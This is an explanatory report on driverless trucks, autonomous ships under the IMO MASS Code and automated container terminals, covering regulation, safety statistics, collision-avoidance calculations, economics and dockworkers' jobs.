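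Gradual expansion is sensible, but it makes the safety record harder to interpret. Daytime miles between Dallas and Houston are weak evidence of how safely a truck will drive through the desert at night, and each release changes the software, so the earlier record comes from an older version.

By October 2026, Aurora had driven more than 500,000 driverless miles, meaning that nobody was driving, though someone was often in the cab. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that a passive observer had ridden in Aurora's first-generation driverless trucks. The second generation, which Aurora introduced in July 2026 on a network of ten routes, runs without an observer. At that point, the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved operating their vehicles with an empty cab.

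Aurora's fleet is still small. Hayek (2026), in *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*, put it at around 20 trucks on the road, while Financial Express gives 30. Aurora said in late October that it would have 200 in operation by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. It had just over 20 more trucks built and expected to reach a production rate of 20 a week in early December. Going from about 50 trucks to 200 in the remaining nine weeks would have meant adding nearly 17 a week on average, which leaves little room for delay.

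Aurora's target is 30,000 trucks by 2030. At 20 a week that would take almost 29 years, so the target depends on truck makers taking over production and building the trucks in large numbers. The haulage company Charger Logistics has agreed to take 500 trucks in 2027 and 2028.

Other companies plan to start driverless operations soon. Kodiak has delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with an observer aboard and plans to start running without one, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in October 2026, as FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports, and Volvo plans its own driverless operations for early 2027. Torc, owned by the truck maker Daimler, also aims to start in 2027, according to the Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black.

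### Warning triangles and the October 2026 exemption

A driverless truck that breaks down on a highway is a hazard to other road users travelling at full speed, whereas one that breaks down in a mine blocks a private road. Texas requires a driverless truck to reach a "minimal-risk condition", or fallback state, if a fault prevents it from driving. The company must also have a plan with instructions for police and fire crews on how to contact its support staff and get the truck off the road.

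A truck with no one aboard also couldn't follow a federal rule that required drivers to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes of stopping on a highway or its shoulder. One had to go about 10 feet from the truck, on the traffic side, and the other two about 100 feet away, one in each direction.

Aurora and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, refused in December 2024, saying the proposal lacked the monitoring needed to ensure safety. Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after receiving a temporary waiver. It applied again in April 2026 and won an exemption that runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031.

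The exemption covers any company running trucks at SAE level 4, at which a vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop. A company has to notify FMCSA before using the exemption and report any crash while the beacons are on or should have been on. The exemption doesn't apply to other safety rules.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, objected that beacons may be useless if the truck is on its side or the lights fail. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), FMCSA conceded that beacons could fail this way, but replied that triangles fall over too, and that drivers sometimes misplace them or are too badly hurt to put them out. It had no data suggesting beacons would fail more often.

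That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the few dozen driverless trucks in service have had too few roadside breakdowns to produce such data either way. A triangle 100 feet behind a truck gives a driver at 65 mph about one second's extra warning, and more if the truck is hidden beyond a bend. A beacon can start flashing immediately and is probably visible from farther off on a straight road. It also spares a person from walking along the shoulder, which is Aurora's main argument. FMCSA could have asked for trials that measured how early approaching drivers slow down or change lanes for each device, by day and night, on bends and on straight roads.

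The Truck Safety Coalition objected more broadly, calling the exemption "regulatory malpractice" because so little information about the trucks was available. The Teamsters union wants a trained person in every heavy truck, for the sake of jobs as well as safety. Neither the rule nor the exemption was designed for a software fault that stops many trucks at once, as outages have done to robotaxis.

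### How many miles would be enough?

Aurora said in early 2026 that it had a perfect safety record after 250,000 driverless miles. Whether such a record means much depends on how rare serious crashes are with human drivers. Suppose trucks with drivers have 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the recent American rate for large trucks. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is:

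P(no fatal crash) = *e*^(−λ*m*)

To be 95% confident that driverless trucks are no worse, they need a run without a fatal crash so long that trucks with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

*m* = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 0.000000015 ≈ 200 million miles

Aurora's 500,000 miles are one four-hundredth of the 200 million required. Trucks with human drivers would have a 99.3% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash, and trucks ten times as dangerous would still have a 93% chance. The exact human rate makes little difference, since a rate of 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would require 230 million miles and a rate of 1.8 would require 166 million.

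If 200 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year, they would need five years to reach 200 million miles. A fleet of 30,000 would take less than two weeks. Aurora could therefore collect the evidence quickly only by first putting thousands of trucks on the road, but the evidence is supposed to inform the decision to put them there.

Trucks much safer than human drivers would also probably fail this test. With half the human rate of fatal crashes, they would average 1.5 in 200 million miles and have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without one. After a single fatal crash, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 316 million miles. The lack of a fatal crash so far therefore doesn't prove that driverless trucks are safer than human drivers, and one in the next few years wouldn't prove that they are more dangerous.

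Regulators can learn more, and sooner, from less serious events. If a type of crash is 100 times as common as fatal crashes, 2 million miles without it would give the same confidence, and 200 trucks could drive that far in under three weeks. But trucks that avoid minor crashes won't necessarily avoid fatal ones, which may have different causes. Experience in mines shows that automation can remove one kind of incident while adding another.

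Aurora's trucks drive mostly on highways in the American South, while the national rate for human drivers includes icy roads, city streets and rural junctions. A fair test would also compare Aurora's trucks with human-driven ones on the same routes, at the same hours and in the same weather. It would count trips that Aurora cancelled because of bad weather, since a human driver might have made them.

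## Autonomous and remotely operated ships

A large ship may need more than a mile to stop, while a driverless truck can usually stop within a few hundred metres. The person or system steering the ship therefore has to act many minutes before a potential collision. There is more time than on a truck to ask someone ashore for advice, but anyone who has to come aboard to help may be hours or days away.

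### What a crew does

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a set of rules for ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The code covers steering, fire, rescue, cargo, mooring and machinery. Some of the crew's work in these areas could move to software or to a remote operations centre, a control room from which people supervise or operate distant ships.

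| Job | What software or people ashore can do | What is hard with nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Watch radar and cameras continuously | Recognising small boats and unusual situations |
| Collision avoidance | Calculate a turn and carry it out | Judging what other ships will do |
| Engineering | Monitor the engines and switch to backups | Repairs |
| Firefighting | Detect a fire and release water or gas | Searching a compartment and putting out what is left |
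| Cargo | Monitor temperature and the ship's stability | Tightening loose lashings |
| Rescue | Search with cameras and talk to survivors | Lifting an exhausted person out of the water |

Physical work is the main obstacle to running ships without a crew. An engineer on board can replace a leaking hose, but operators in a control room can only switch to a spare pump, so an uncrewed ship needs more duplicate machinery. In a narrow channel, even a short power failure can be disastrous, as when the Dali lost power and hit a bridge in Baltimore in 2024.

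For rescues, the IMO wants equipment that works without a crew's help and a way for survivors to speak to the control centre once aboard, but an unconscious person couldn't use either.

The main safety argument for autonomy is that people make mistakes. The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) attributes roughly 80% of maritime accidents to human error. That figure doesn't count the accidents that crews prevented, and automation can shift human errors instead of removing them, as it did at the mines.

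### A collision-avoidance decision, step by step

An autonomous ship must first detect other ships. Radar measures their distance and direction, cameras help identify them, and most large ships also broadcast their position and course by radio. A small wooden boat may reflect radar poorly and broadcast nothing, so the ship's software has to combine all three sources, and it must do so without counting the same boat twice.

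It then tracks each ship, estimating its course and speed from successive positions. Suppose the software's own ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship, 4.3 nautical miles east and 2.6 north of it, is heading west at 16 knots.

The third step is to predict how close the two will come. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to the software's own ship and **v** is its relative velocity, the time to the closest approach and the distance at that moment are:

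*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

*d* = |**r** + *t***v**|

Here **r** = (4.3, 2.6) and **v** = (−16, −12), so *t* = 100/400 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. By then the other ship's relative position will be (0.3, −0.4), half a mile away. An error of two degrees in its estimated course could put that distance anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 miles. Suppose the developer has set the minimum distance at one mile, so the software has to act.

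Next the software applies the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). When the paths of two ships under engine power cross, the one that has the other on its right must keep clear and, if it can, avoid passing in front. The software's ship has the other on its right and would pass in front of it, so it has to give way.

Finally, the software calculates the results of several manoeuvres and chooses one. A 20-degree turn to the right would cut the closest distance to about 300 metres, because the ship would no longer pass well in front of the other but would not yet pass well behind it. A 45-degree turn would take it behind the other ship at a distance of just over a mile. These figures assume that the ship turns instantly, but a real system has to model how slowly a loaded ship responds. It also repeats the whole calculation as new measurements arrive.

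### Why "good seamanship" is hard to code

In automated collision avoidance, the geometry is easier than choosing the thresholds for action. The COLREGs require action in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship, but they don't define either in minutes or miles. Developers have to pick the numbers themselves, and a one-mile minimum passing distance that suits the open sea would keep a ship out of a busy harbour. IMO's new Code doesn't supply numbers either, but calls for timely action that does not create another intolerable risk.

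Some rules depend on what the other ship's officers are thinking. In the example, the ship heading west must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not giving way, and it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Software on the westbound ship would have to decide when the other ship's failure to give way has become apparent. It could turn too early, when the other ship may still turn into the same water, or wait until turning can no longer prevent a collision.

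The rules for pairs of ships can conflict when three ships meet. A ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another at the same time. An experienced officer would often avoid this by slowing down or turning before either rule applied.

Different rules also apply in fog. When ships are not in sight of each other, neither has the right to hold its course. Ships are "in sight" when one can be seen visually from the other, and the 1972 text does not settle whether that includes a ship that shows up on a thermal camera but that no human eye could make out. The COLREGs also allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and nobody can list in advance all the cases where that would be right.

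Developers can code the clear rules and set operating limits that keep the ship away from the hardest situations. IMO suggests, as an example, a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Such a limit helps only if the system can predict when traffic will exceed it, because other ships may arrive faster than the ship can leave.

### Ships in service and on trial

Most ships that their owners call autonomous still have people aboard. The Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship built for the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara, began commercial voyages in southern Norway in 2022 with a crew, which the company planned to remove in stages. Another Norwegian electric ship, the Marit, is designed to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in July 2026 it was still carrying two people, who could take control,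 while it awaited final approval.

The Reach Remote 1 is an uncrewed 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, with operators ashore. It carries no freight, so it avoids the problems of handling cargo and docking at busy terminals.

Japan has the largest programme, MEGURI2040, which the Nippon Foundation began in 2020. Its four current ships passed government inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026, as described in The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026):

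- The Olympia Dream Seto, a passenger ferry, serves the island of Shodoshima.
- The Genbu, a container ship, sails between Kobe and Tokyo.
- The Hokuren Maru No. 2 carries wheeled cargo between Kushiro and Hitachi, through waters with fishing boats and thick fog.
- The Mikage, a small container ship, sails between Kobe and Nagoya.

The Genbu is the only one of the four ships designed for autonomy from the start. It is about 134 metres long and holds 696 TEU, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation*. It can dock automatically, and staff ashore can monitor its engines. Two shore centres support the fleet, and one is a mobile unit that can be towed to safety in a disaster.

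The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes these voyages as "crewless". But a photograph the foundation published elsewhere shows a crew member watching screens on the Genbu's bridge at night. The foundation also says the technology will reduce crews' workloads, but it does not give the number of people on each ship. The inspections appear to have established that the navigation system can work without human intervention in certain waters, but not that the ship can sail without a crew.

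The foundation also describes the ships as "Level 4", a term it borrowed from the scale for self-driving cars because IMO was still discussing definitions for ships. The foundation wants autonomous navigation to account for half of Japan's domestic shipping by 2040. That target is much easier to reach if it includes fully crewed ships with a certified navigation system than if it includes only uncrewed ships.

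Elsewhere, too, owners let the software do less alone than it has done in trials. In Rotterdam, the Letitia, a 135-metre inland container vessel, autonomously left one terminal, sailed through normal traffic and docked at another, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*. One successful trip can't establish how often the system would fail. The companies involved are now putting parts of it into products that assist skippers, who remain responsible and can intervene at any moment.

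### Losing the connection

The safest response when a ship loses its connection to shore depends on which functions were remote. A ship steered by a person ashore is left with nobody steering it, while one steered by software aboard can carry on, but without anyone ashore able to correct it.

IMO recommends duplicate connections, so that a single failure doesn't reduce capacity, and a fallback state for when the connection becomes inadequate. It leaves the choice of fallback state to the ship's designers and the government that approves the ship. A mine truck can stop when it loses its network, but a ship without power or an anchor drifts. In a two-knot current it would move a nautical mile in half an hour, possibly into a shipping lane or onto rocks. The ship could instead hold position with its engines, sail to a quieter area, or drop anchor where the water is shallow enough. For this reason,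 IMO wants anchors that can be released remotely or automatically.

The two people aboard the Marit could take over, but the Reach Remote 1 carries no one, so its onboard systems would have to reach a safe state without help.

The ship must also be able to leave the fallback state safely, which some mine trucks failed to do. The Code treats recovery as part of the fallback plan and calls for testing it. It also recommends safeguards against machinery starting remotely while someone aboard is working on it.

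### The MASS Code

The Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as voluntary guidance for cargo ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage. The Code applies to individual functions, so it can cover a ship whose crew handles everything else.

IMO describes the Code as goal-based, although its first two parts are prescriptive and only the third is goal-based, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). For each function, the third part sets a goal, the requirements for reaching it and usually the performance expected. For example, a navigation system must be able to follow the COLREGs to avoid collisions, but the designer can choose the sensors and software. This keeps the rules from going out of date as technology changes, but two governments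 could accept different evidence that the same goal has been met.

To get a certificate, the owner first describes what the ship will do, where, and who or what performs each task. A risk assessment then has to show that the ship will be as safe as a conventional one. It must cover both single faults and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a fire that disables the main navigation computer and its backup.

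Testing is difficult because shipbuilders can't easily build full-scale prototypes the way carmakers do, as the Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) points out. They use simulation during design instead. The IMO accepts simulation as part of the evidence, but not as a replacement for full-scale tests. A provisional certificate lets a ship begin operating in a limited area while those tests continue.

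A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. Only one location may control a ship at a time, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. These rules matter because the expected savings depend on sharing staff between ships. Krogness describes screens that normally show a shore crew only the most critical information about several ships, then switch to a full view of any ship that needs help. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew has to take over some of them.

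A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, even when software is navigating. The master may be ashore only if nobody is aboard, so a ship like the Marit, with two people aboard, would need its master aboard. Masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge of a ship at a time. The manning rules do not expressly prevent one master from being responsible for several ships.

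The rule about the master's location is also hard to reconcile with the rules on rescue, because an uncrewed ship that picks up survivors then has people aboard while its master is ashore. IMO clearly expects such rescues, so it probably didn't intend the rule to apply to survivors, but the wording makes no exception for them.

IMO plans to correct problems like this before the Code becomes binding. According to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a framework for gathering experience is due to start in December 2026. A mandatory version of the Code is due to be developed in 2028, adopted by 1 July 2030, and enter into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for mandatory rules, but that seems to be the date for drafting them rather than adopting them.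 Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force.

Their doubts are reasonable. The Code covers ships under the main international safety convention, which mostly regulates international voyages. The Japanese ships and the Marit sail domestic routes, the Letitia is an inland vessel and the Reach Remote 1 is probably too small to be covered. Governments can still apply the Code to such ships and report the results, but a ferry route or a fjord crossing provides little evidence about an ocean voyage. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), IMO could adopt the mandatory version before it has finished gathering experience.

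### Can a ship be autonomous under human oversight?

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that the Code contradicts itself because it defines autonomy as control without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. Friedman therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

Friedman was working from a draft because the final text was not yet public, but the adopted version still contains both ideas. It defines autonomous processes or equipment as those designed to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. It also says that crew or remote operators should be able to supervise the system, check its decisions and override it.

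The final text weakens one of Friedman's supporting arguments, that the Code requires a minimum number of people aboard, because it allows remote operators to fill the required roles. It also largely answers whether a remote operations centre could run with no people in it, by defining a remote operator as a qualified person.

One possible reply to the main objection is that a ship can have autonomous steering and a human master without contradiction, because autonomy applies to individual functions while oversight covers the whole ship. The history of the Code supports this. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes an earlier scheme that sorted whole ships into degrees of autonomy, the highest being a "fully autonomous ship", but the adopted definition applies to processes and equipment.

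But the reply doesn't fit the rest of the text, which also requires oversight of individual functions. The navigation system must have an override, and the master must approve each voyage plan before the system uses it. A better reply is that "without human intervention" describes what the equipment can do, which doesn't contradict a requirement that people oversee it and be able to intervene. This arrangement is known as having a human on the loop.

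IMO says that the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. That matches level 3 on the scale for cars, so a ship that complied would be less independent than the "Level 4" label suggests.

In the earlier example, an immediate 45-degree turn left just over a mile between the ships. If the software alerted a remote officer at that point and the officer took five minutes to understand the situation, the same turn would leave about half a mile. After ten minutes, it would bring the ships' centres within about 60 metres of each other, and ships the size of the Genbu would collide. The officer could turn harder or slow down, but would have little room for error. These figures also assume that no second ship needs the officer's attention.

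IMO says operators should have "ample time" to take over but gives no figure. The mandatory version could require designers to state, for each function, how much warning the system will give and how long a person needs to take over, and to test both with officers who are already watching other ships. If the warning is too short, the ship would have to be safe without the takeover.

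## The economic case and the dispute over jobs

Terminal managers name safety as their main reason for automating, according to Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023) in *Container terminal automation*, but the next three reasons are the cost of handling each container, consistent performance and labour costs. The economic argument usually runs as follows:

1. Machines can work longer hours than people.
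2. Their performance varies less.
3. They need less labour.
4. They fit more containers onto the same land.
5. Automated terminals should therefore be faster and cheaper.

These four premises are not enough to support the conclusion. An automated crane that works all night may still move fewer containers than one with a driver, and the savings have to exceed its extra purchase cost.

### Hours, consistency, labour and land

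Machines can work around the clock, but the rest of the supply chain may not. For its 2024 report, GAO interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and other interested parties. A few said that working 24 hours a day increases throughput. Others said it doesn't help, because lorry drivers don't want to come at all hours and warehouses close. Rain or fog can also blind a crane's cameras when a driver in the cab could still see. Chinese terminals worked around the clock before they automated, so they had little to gain from longer hours.

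There is better evidence for consistency. Knatz and colleagues asked managers at 32 automated terminals, about half of those then operating, to rate their reasons for automating and the results on a scale from 0 to 7. The managers rated steadier performance among the largest benefits, though it was smaller than they had expected. However, automation suits steady traffic better, because a terminal can hire fewer dockworkers in a quiet week but still has to pay for idle cranes. In a 2021 study summarised in Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), the International Transport Forum therefore considered automation a poor fit for ports that mainly transfer containers between ships, where volumes fluctuate more. Some of GAO's interviewees thought such ports suited automation well, because moving boxes from ship to ship is simpler than sending them inland. Knatz and colleagues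 found no strong relationship either way.

Labour can account for half of a conventional terminal's operating costs, so the possible savings are large. All but one of the 32 terminals reported some saving. Two of the 13 that had given labour costs the highest rating as a reason to automate saved less than they had expected. One American operator told GAO that its total labour costs rose after automation, partly because it handled more cargo, though its labour cost per container may still have fallen.

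The strongest premise is that automation makes better use of land. Automated cranes can stack containers closer together, and the same American operator said that rebuilding its terminal had doubled capacity. In the survey by Knatz and colleagues, terminals in the United States and Pacific Asia gained more from their land than they had expected, while European terminals gained about as much as expected. But some of the improvement comes from better planning software, which a conventional terminal could also buy.

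### Are automated terminals faster?

Most studies have found no general speed advantage for automated terminals. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed more than 40 people from ports, suppliers, universities and shipping companies in 2017 and published the results in 2018. Respondents expected automation to raise productivity by 10–35% but reported that it had caused a fall of 7–15%. One executive said that quay cranes averaged somewhere in the low 20s for moves per hour at fully automated terminals and in the high 30s at many conventional ones. That gap of roughly 40% can't be typical if the usual loss is 7–15%.

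The International Transport Forum reached a similar conclusion in 2021 after comparing ports' performance, handling costs and safety. It found automated ports "generally not more productive" than conventional ones, and thought a port's size, location and specialisation mattered more. GAO found no performance data available, so its findings rest on interviews. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. But most interviewees said simpler automation, such as gates that read number plates, had improved performance.

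Researchers at CENIT, a Spanish transport research centre, also found no evidence that automated terminals were more productive, according to CIMNE's *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023). They used interviews, published crane rates and a World Bank index of port performance. Port News' *Automation?* describes a report with the same conclusion that CENIT produced for two international dockworkers' organisations. CENIT's work for those organisations is a reason for caution about its findings, but GAO and the International Transport Forum had no such client.

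Individual terminals have missed their targets too. Knatz and colleagues report that the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles planned for 27 moves per crane-hour but at first achieved 20. APM Terminals' automated site at Maasvlakte 2, in Rotterdam, failed to match the company's older conventional terminal nearby. The company blamed low volume and decided to expand the site. TBA Group, which designs automated terminals, reports rates above 35 moves an hour in simulation in *Applying new technologies in an existing automated terminal*, but concedes that live terminals often do worse.

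The McKinsey survey is now mainly of historical interest. McKinsey carried it out just before Shanghai opened Yangshan phase IV, and in the same year that Qingdao's automated terminal began operating. More terminals are automated now, and the best evidence that automation can be fast comes from China.

### Qingdao's 61 containers an hour

The Straits Times reports a claim by Qingdao's automated terminal that each of its cranes can handle 61 containers an hour, more than double the rate at conventional docks. The figure is probably a rounded record for a single ship. Li (2025), in *This innovation team in China's Qingdao sets 12 world records*, gives the terminal's twelfth record as 60.9 containers an hour. Zhao (2024), in *Container terminal sets record for efficiency*, covers the eleventh record, and Port Technology International's *Qingdao Port's automated terminal breaks container handling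 record* (2025) covers the thirteenth. The only overall average comes from a September 2022 report by the port group.

| Date | Rate per crane-hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 26.1 | First commercial operation |
| June 2022 | 60.18 | One ship |
| September 2022 | 36.2 | The terminal's average |
| December 2024 | 60.6 | One unloading task |
| Reported May 2025 | 60.9 | Twelfth record |
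| 22 May 2025 | 62.62 | Unloading one ship |

In 2022 Qingdao's record was 66% higher than its average, so the "more than double" claim appears to compare its best performance with other ports' ordinary ones. Its average of 36.2 was slightly below the high 30s that McKinsey's executive gave for many conventional terminals. It was also below the rate of more than 40 at Barcelona's semi-automated terminal, according to *The past, the present and especially the future of automation* in PierNext, which the port of Barcelona publishes. But Qingdao says it performs more than 50% better than comparable foreign terminals, which implies a foreign rate of about 24 or less and fits the executive's "low 20s". Qingdao was probably well ahead of other automated terminals in 2022 and about level with good conventional ones.

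The average may have risen since. Port Technology International reports that an upgrade in April 2025 cut handling time by nearly 20 seconds per container. If every lift became that much quicker, an average of 36.2 would rise to about 45.

The press reports probably also have the unit wrong. They give the records in TEU, but the port group's reports count boxes, whatever their length. The port's own 2022 record was in boxes, and the later records follow closely from it. If all the containers were forty-footers, 60.9 TEU would be only about 30 boxes.

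The port also does not specify whether its rates are gross or net. A gross rate divides the number of moves by all the time a crane spends assigned to a ship, while a net rate leaves out certain stoppages. A crane that makes 288 moves in ten hours, two of them idle, has a gross rate of 28.8 moves per hour and a net rate of 36. Comparing one port's net rate with another's gross rate could therefore make the first port look 25% faster even if their cranes performed identically.

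The port group publishes the figures itself. For the 2022 record, a companion report lists the ship as the issuer of the certificate. The ship is a customer, so its confirmation has some value but isn't an independent audit, and a ship's officers can't confirm the terminal's average. The records in December 2024 and May 2025 also came from unloading, which is easier than loading because the boxes don't have to reach the crane in a set order.

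Even a fair comparison of crane rates wouldn't isolate the effect of automation, because China's big ports also have high volumes and newly built terminals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Reuters that China automates quickly partly because it has no independent unions to slow it down. Subsidies differ too. In the survey by Knatz and colleagues, respondents from only four terminals considered subsidies a major reason for automating, and those terminals were in China and Japan.

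Shipping lines care more about how long their ships spend in port than about how fast each crane works. Time in port also depends on how many cranes work on each ship and how long the ship waits. The World Bank's 2025 index measures time in port at over 400 ports, according to S&P Global's *Container Port Performance Index 2025 Reveals Ports' Pivotal Role* (2026). PortNews' *Fuzhou tops the 2025 Container Port Performance Index* (2026) lists four Chinese ports in the top five. They include Mawan, which has an automated terminal, but not Qingdao.

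### Can the savings pay for the machines?

A slower terminal can still make more money if its costs fall far enough. McKinsey's respondents reported that operating costs had fallen by 15–35%, compared with the 25–55% they thought possible. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal justifies the investment if its operating costs are 25% lower than a conventional terminal's, or if they are 10% lower and productivity is 30% higher. Some terminals therefore cut costs enough, but lower productivity reduced the benefit. At some automated ports, the return on capital was up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8%.

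The time it takes to recover an investment can make it look better than it is. Suppose the extra equipment costs $300 million, lasts 20 years and saves $25 million a year. It pays for itself in 12 years. But an owner who wants a return of 8% a year needs annual savings of:

*A* = *Kr* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) = 300 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^(−20)) ≈ $30.6 million

Here *K* is the cost in millions of dollars, *r* the required return and *n* the life in years. The investment falls short by more than $5 million a year. To earn 8%, equipment that lasts 20 years has to pay for itself in just under ten. A few American ports and operators told GAO that automated cargo-handling equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be near or past the end of its life. One of GAO's interviewees estimated that a port must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to earn a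 return, and most American ports handle less.

Managers surveyed by Knatz and colleagues were more positive. Those at all 32 terminals said the cost per container had fallen, though on average by less than they had hoped. But they were evaluating projects their own companies had chosen, and managers at nearly half of the world's automated terminals didn't respond.

AI software usually needs less capital than new cranes, so it should be easier to justify. In November 2026, Boston Consulting Group and the industry association TIC 4.0 published a survey of 103 industry experts. Bylett (2026), in *AI commercial returns questioned…*, reports that 44% of companies were scaling up AI or were further along. But 41% of respondents named uncertain returns as the biggest obstacle to using more AI, ahead of data quality (32%) and fitting it into existing systems (30%). Only 18% reported a better experience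 for customers.

These are opinions rather than measured returns, and an uncertain return may not be low. The survey also groups different tasks and degrees of use. For example, 62% of companies were using or exploring AI to read shipping documents, but that is weak evidence about software that dispatches vehicles.

Shanghai's port group says AI has cut the time it takes to resolve equipment faults by an average of 20%. If a crane spends 5% of its working time waiting for such repairs, that would free only 1% of its time. The Chinese government credits an AI platform at Ningbo-Zhoushan with lowering average transport costs by 6.7%. This is a more direct measure of commercial benefit, but establishing that AI caused the drop would require a comparison with similar cargo outside the platform.

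### Auckland abandons its project

Surveys of working automated terminals leave out abandoned projects. Ports of Auckland, in New Zealand, began an automation project in 2016 to fit more containers onto a cramped city site. It bought driverless straddle carriers, tall machines that lift a container between their legs, carry it and stack it. In June 2022, after repeated delays, the company ended the project and wrote off about NZ$65 million. It could still use the carriers with drivers.

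Auckland had a good reason to automate, since it was short of land. But it handled less than a million TEU a year, well under half the minimum that GAO's interviewee suggested, and it was converting a terminal that had to keep working. Two operators told GAO that it is easier to build an automated terminal on undeveloped land, because a conversion may interrupt operations and raise costs. Auckland's failure is strong evidence that a shortage of land isn't enough to make automation succeed, though it is weak evidence against automating a large new terminal like Yangshan phase IV.

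Stopping may still have been the right choice. The money already spent was gone either way, so the port had to weigh only the remaining cost and delay against the future benefits.

### The 2024 dock strike

Dockworkers have opposed automation for decades, but have sometimes bargained for a share of the gains instead. Knatz and colleagues note that shipping lines using American East Coast and Gulf ports pay royalties to members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), based on the weight of container cargo. The International Transport Forum describes other ports that offered workers higher wages or early retirement in return for accepting automation.

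On 1 October 2024 the ILA went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas over pay and automation. It returned to work after three days, when employers offered a 62% wage rise over six years but left automation for further talks. CBS News quoted Chris Tang, a supply-chain academic, as saying that American ports lagged behind partly because unions had blocked new technology. Schuler (2024) reports in *U.S. Port Efficiency Rankings Spark Heated Debate as ILA-USMX Labor Negotiations Intensify* that the ILA disputed the port rankings that the media were using against it.

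Unions can't be the whole reason US ports lag foreign ports in automation, because GAO found that foreign ports also have more cargo over which to spread the cost of equipment. S&P Global suggests that the lag may make little competitive difference. An importer in Ohio, for example, can't easily send its cargo through Shanghai instead.

The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, and ILA members ratified a contract that runs until September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment, which works without human interaction. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment under agreed conditions. According to press accounts, they must add at least one union job for each new semi-automated crane.

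Under that last term, an employer that bought 25 automated stacking cranes would have to add at least 25 jobs, even though one person may be enough to supervise them all. This would eliminate most of the potential labour saving. The employer could still stack containers more densely, which is the benefit with the best evidence. The contract therefore favours automation that expands a terminal over automation that only replaces its workers.

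### Jobs lost and jobs created

Two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have become the main American test of how port automation affects jobs. The West Coast dockworkers' union commissioned a 2022 study by the Economic Roundtable, a research organisation. According to SupplyChainBrain, the study found that automation there had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 600. A rival study commissioned the same year by the employers' association found that paid hours had grown faster at the automated terminals than at the others.

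Both findings could be true. Total working hours equal the number of containers multiplied by the hours each one needs. If automation cuts the hours per container by 30% and volume grows by 50%, total hours rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). The employers can then say that work has increased, and the union can say that the extra containers would have created more work without automation. Deciding between these arguments requires an estimate of how much cargo the terminal would have handled without automation. If the extra containers came from a neighbouring terminal, that terminal's workers lost hours too.

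Employers also argue that automation improves the work that remains. Operators told GAO about crane drivers who had moved from cabs into air-conditioned offices, and gate clerks who no longer stood among nearly 5,000 lorries a day. One said its automated equipment needed fewer workers, but expanding onto new land had created hundreds of jobs. Another said it had cut dockworkers' jobs but added skilled ones. The new jobs don't help dockworkers who can't get them. McKinsey's respondents said filling specialised technical posts was their biggest problem, and even experienced engineers could take five years to train.

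A union told GAO that terminals automate to shift money from workers to operators. This can be partly true even where automation lowers total costs, because the saving has to go to someone. Taxpayers may also lose. The International Transport Forum pointed out that taxes on the extra profits often don't replace the income tax of the displaced workers, and that some of the new tax revenue goes to the country that makes the equipment (reported in inforMARE's *Port automation?*, 2021). The loss is smaller where labour is scarce and workers soon find other jobs. The Forum wanted port companies to publish their evaluations so that unions and governments could check the assumptions.

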